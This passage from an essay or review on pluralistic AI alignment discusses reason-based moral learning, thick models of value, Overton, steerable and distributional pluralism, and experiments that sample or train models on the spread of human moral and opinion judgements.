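A system can also keep concerns apart by storing them as reasons instead of scores. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes an agent that delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge or drowning in the river below. The agent learns default rules, which apply unless a higher-ranked rule conflicts with them. One rule makes a person in the water a reason to attempt a rescue, and another makes a person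 on the bridge a reason not to push past.

If the agent ignores someone who is drowning, a moral judge tells it which reason it overlooked, and the agent adds a rule for that reason. The judge can also correct how the agent ranks its rules. Separate parts of the system then carry out the obligations. A filter blocks moves that would push someone off the bridge, and a trained network steers the agent to people who need rescuing.

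Dargasz built a prototype and tested it in simulated bridge worlds, with a program acting as the judge. The prototype learned reasons from the judge's corrections and acted on them, though the tests also exposed limitations. This approach could help with a neglected concern such as promise-keeping, because one correction can add a reason, whereas one comparison among many thousands barely changes a reward model.

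Conflicts between rules remain difficult. Dargasz writes that if an agent has learned to rank rescue higher, it is arguably reasoning soundly when it pushes one person off the bridge to save another. Many people who refuse to push anyone in the footbridge dilemma would disagree. Dargasz also discusses the problem that a ranking of rules takes little account of how likely each outcome is. A rule about promises could then outrank a rule about care even when the promise is trivial and the danger is serious.

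### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues call for something more general, which they name thick models of value. These are structured ways of representing values and norms. They should distinguish what people value from passing tastes, addictions and the effects of outside pressure. They should also represent shared norms and commitments, such as keeping promises, and preserve enough of the justification for a value to guide decisions in new situations. For example, a thick model might record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible.

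Edelman and colleagues compare such a model to a grammar, which restricts what counts as a sentence but leaves people free to choose what to say. A grammar of values can still exclude some convictions. For example, someone has to decide whether a woman's obedience to a religious leader is a value or the result of pressure. People have tried out the values cards behind the moral graph, an early example of the approach. Its proponents describe the wider programme, which extends to markets and democratic institutions, as "still mostly theoretical".

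Ghasemi and Crowley's roadmap is also untested. In their design, a filter first blocks forbidden acts, and a second component chooses between a policy built around stable traits such as honesty and one that aims at good outcomes. They ask whether such a system can avoid turning all its ethical guidance back into a single reward.

### Three forms of pluralism

Language models offer another possibility, because one model can express many points of view. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and a different group of colleagues from those behind Value Kaleidoscope distinguish three forms of pluralism:

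- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.
- A steerable model adopts a perspective that a user or developer chooses.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as people in a given population would.

These three kinds of model have very different effects on a minority concern. Suppose that 100 people ask whether to sell family land that contains a grandfather's grave, and five of them believe they have a duty to tend it. An Overton-pluralistic model would mention the duty to all 100. A steerable model would give it weight for the five, if they mentioned their belief. A distributional model would base its answer on the duty about 5% of the time, whoever was asking, so each of the five would be unlikely to get such an answer, and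 most of the people who got one would not share the belief.

Overton pluralism seems the most useful for advising someone who has not yet made up her mind. But someone has to define which answers are reasonable, and they could exclude a duty to the dead. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* also warns of false balance, in which a poorly defined set of reasonable answers makes a weak position look as credible as a strong one. A long list of considerations can include a duty without helping anyone judge how much it matters.

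Steerability suits people who know what they believe and are willing to say so. Developers can steer a model with a written instruction or by changing its internal representations, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalisation as steering. But a steered model may imitate a perspective without following its reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how models reached decisions under the policies of different organisations. In one domain, models had similar accuracy even though the decision process of some matched the intended policy much better than that of others. Likewise, an assistant could give a devout user acceptable answers to common questions but an unacceptable answer to an unusual one.

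Distributional pluralism is better suited to a model used in place of a survey. Base models already have some of it, since their answers partly match the opinions in their training text. This form of pluralism is also the easiest to measure, which may be why several recent experiments use it.

### Sampling values by topic

Russo and colleagues tried to reproduce the spread of human verdicts in their Reddit dilemmas. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, leaves the model unchanged and varies its instructions. It starts by counting how often people mentioned each of 60 values, both overall and in dilemmas on a particular topic. It then blends the two counts with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard tool for estimating a set of shares that add up to 1. In the usual form of this estimate, the share of a value v within a topic is

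share of v = (α × overall share of v + mentions of v in the topic) / (α + all mentions in the topic)

Russo and colleagues set α to 10, which works like adding ten mentions to each topic, divided among the values in the same proportions as all mentions. If child welfare made up 1% of all mentions but ten of the 40 in a small topic, its estimated share of that topic would be (0.1 + 10) / 50, or about 20%.

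For a dilemma that 32 people judged, the method draws 32 value profiles from these shares. A profile might give child welfare a weight of 0.5, honesty 0.3 and harmony 0.2. The model judges the dilemma once with each profile, and the researchers compare the split in its judgements with the split in the human judgements.

| Measure | Before | With Dynamic Moral Profiling | People |
|---|---|---|---|
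| Average gap between model and human verdicts | 22 points | 8 points | – |
| Gap on dilemmas that divided people most | 31 points | 5 points | – |
| Share of mentions that went to models' ten favourite values | 81.6% | 51.3% | – |
| Variety of values, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Russo and colleagues report these changes as a 64.3% improvement in agreement with human verdicts and a 13.1% increase in the variety of values. The gap fell from 24 points to 11 on 300 further dilemmas that they had not used to build the list of values, so the improvement was not limited to the dilemmas they had used.

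The 5-point gap is less impressive than it looks, because where people split between 50–50 and 60–40, a model that approved of the conduct exactly half the time would also be off by only 0 to 10 points. Varied instructions could bring a model close to an even split without making it disagree for the reasons people do. Since the average gap is 8 points, the gap must also be more than 8 points on some dilemmas where people agreed more, and the method may be adding disagreement there.

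Matching Reddit users is a limited test because the profiles come from the same forum as the verdicts, so success shows that the method can reproduce one community's opinions. The method also samples values by how common they are in a topic, so it may not preserve the combinations that individuals hold. For example, a person who always connects duty to parents with religious faith could add to the count for each value without any profile containing both. Values that people rarely mention will also rarely appear in profiles, however much they matter to those who hold them.

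Because users normally see only one reply, Russo and colleagues also made an Overton version that merges several profiles into a single answer. One hundred people each compared merged answers with ordinary ones for five dilemmas. They rated the merged answers as distinctly more pluralistic and about as clear and useful, but preferred them in only 51.6% of comparisons. Developers who relied on preference ratings alone would have little incentive to train a model to answer this way.

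### Training on human answers

Training a model on people's answers might have a more lasting effect than varying its instructions. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judgements of fairness. Each of 150 people imagined being one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure, and answered ten questions about whether their share was acceptable or whether they would swap it for another pirate's. Models applied stricter standards of fairness than people did. They were also less generous, since a substantial fraction of people made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

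Han and colleagues then fine-tuned two open models, Phi-4-14B and Gemma-3-27B, on the human answers. Phi-4 improved on questions about whether a share was acceptable, but only because it gave the most common human answer instead of distinguishing fair shares from unfair ones. Gemma's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40%. The researchers call the gains uneven and largely superficial.

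A model can score well on a simple measure by copying the majority. If three out of four people accept a share, a model that always accepts it matches 75% of the individual answers and 100% of the majority verdicts, but its answers leave out the fourth person's objection.

Han and colleagues blame the small amount of data, not fine-tuning in general. They had 1,500 answers to 372 questions, or about four per question, which is too few to estimate how opinion divides on each one. How they recorded the models' answers may also have contributed. They normally recorded only each open model's most likely answer. If they did the same after fine-tuning, a model that had learned a 75–25 split would still have given the majority answer every time. That would not explain why Phi-4 failed to distinguish fair shares from unfair ones.

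Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, had more promising results from training a model on the percentages themselves. The penalty for each survey question was

penalty = −[sum over all answers of P(answer) × log Q(answer)]

where P is the share of people who gave an answer and Q is the probability that the model gives it. The penalty is lowest when the two match. On one question, 53.8% of people thought that more education spending should be a top priority and 3.9% thought the government should not do it at all. A model that learned only the most common answer would ignore the 3.9%, but under this formula it would pay a penalty for doing so.

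Jo trained a small Llama model on 70% of about 1,500 questions from US opinion surveys. On questions it had not seen, its average distance from the human answers was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model. Spreading the original model's probabilities more evenly, by the same amount for every question, reduced the distance to 0.17. More than half of the improvement might have come from making the answers less confident rather than from learning more about what people think.

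The Reddit dilemmas, with about 32 judgements each, would allow a similar experiment on moral questions. Researchers could train a model on how people's judgements split on some dilemmas, then check whether its answers to the others still include less common verdicts and the reasons behind them. They would also need to test its other abilities. When Jo trained the same small model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it matched people's answers better but lost its ability to write creatively.
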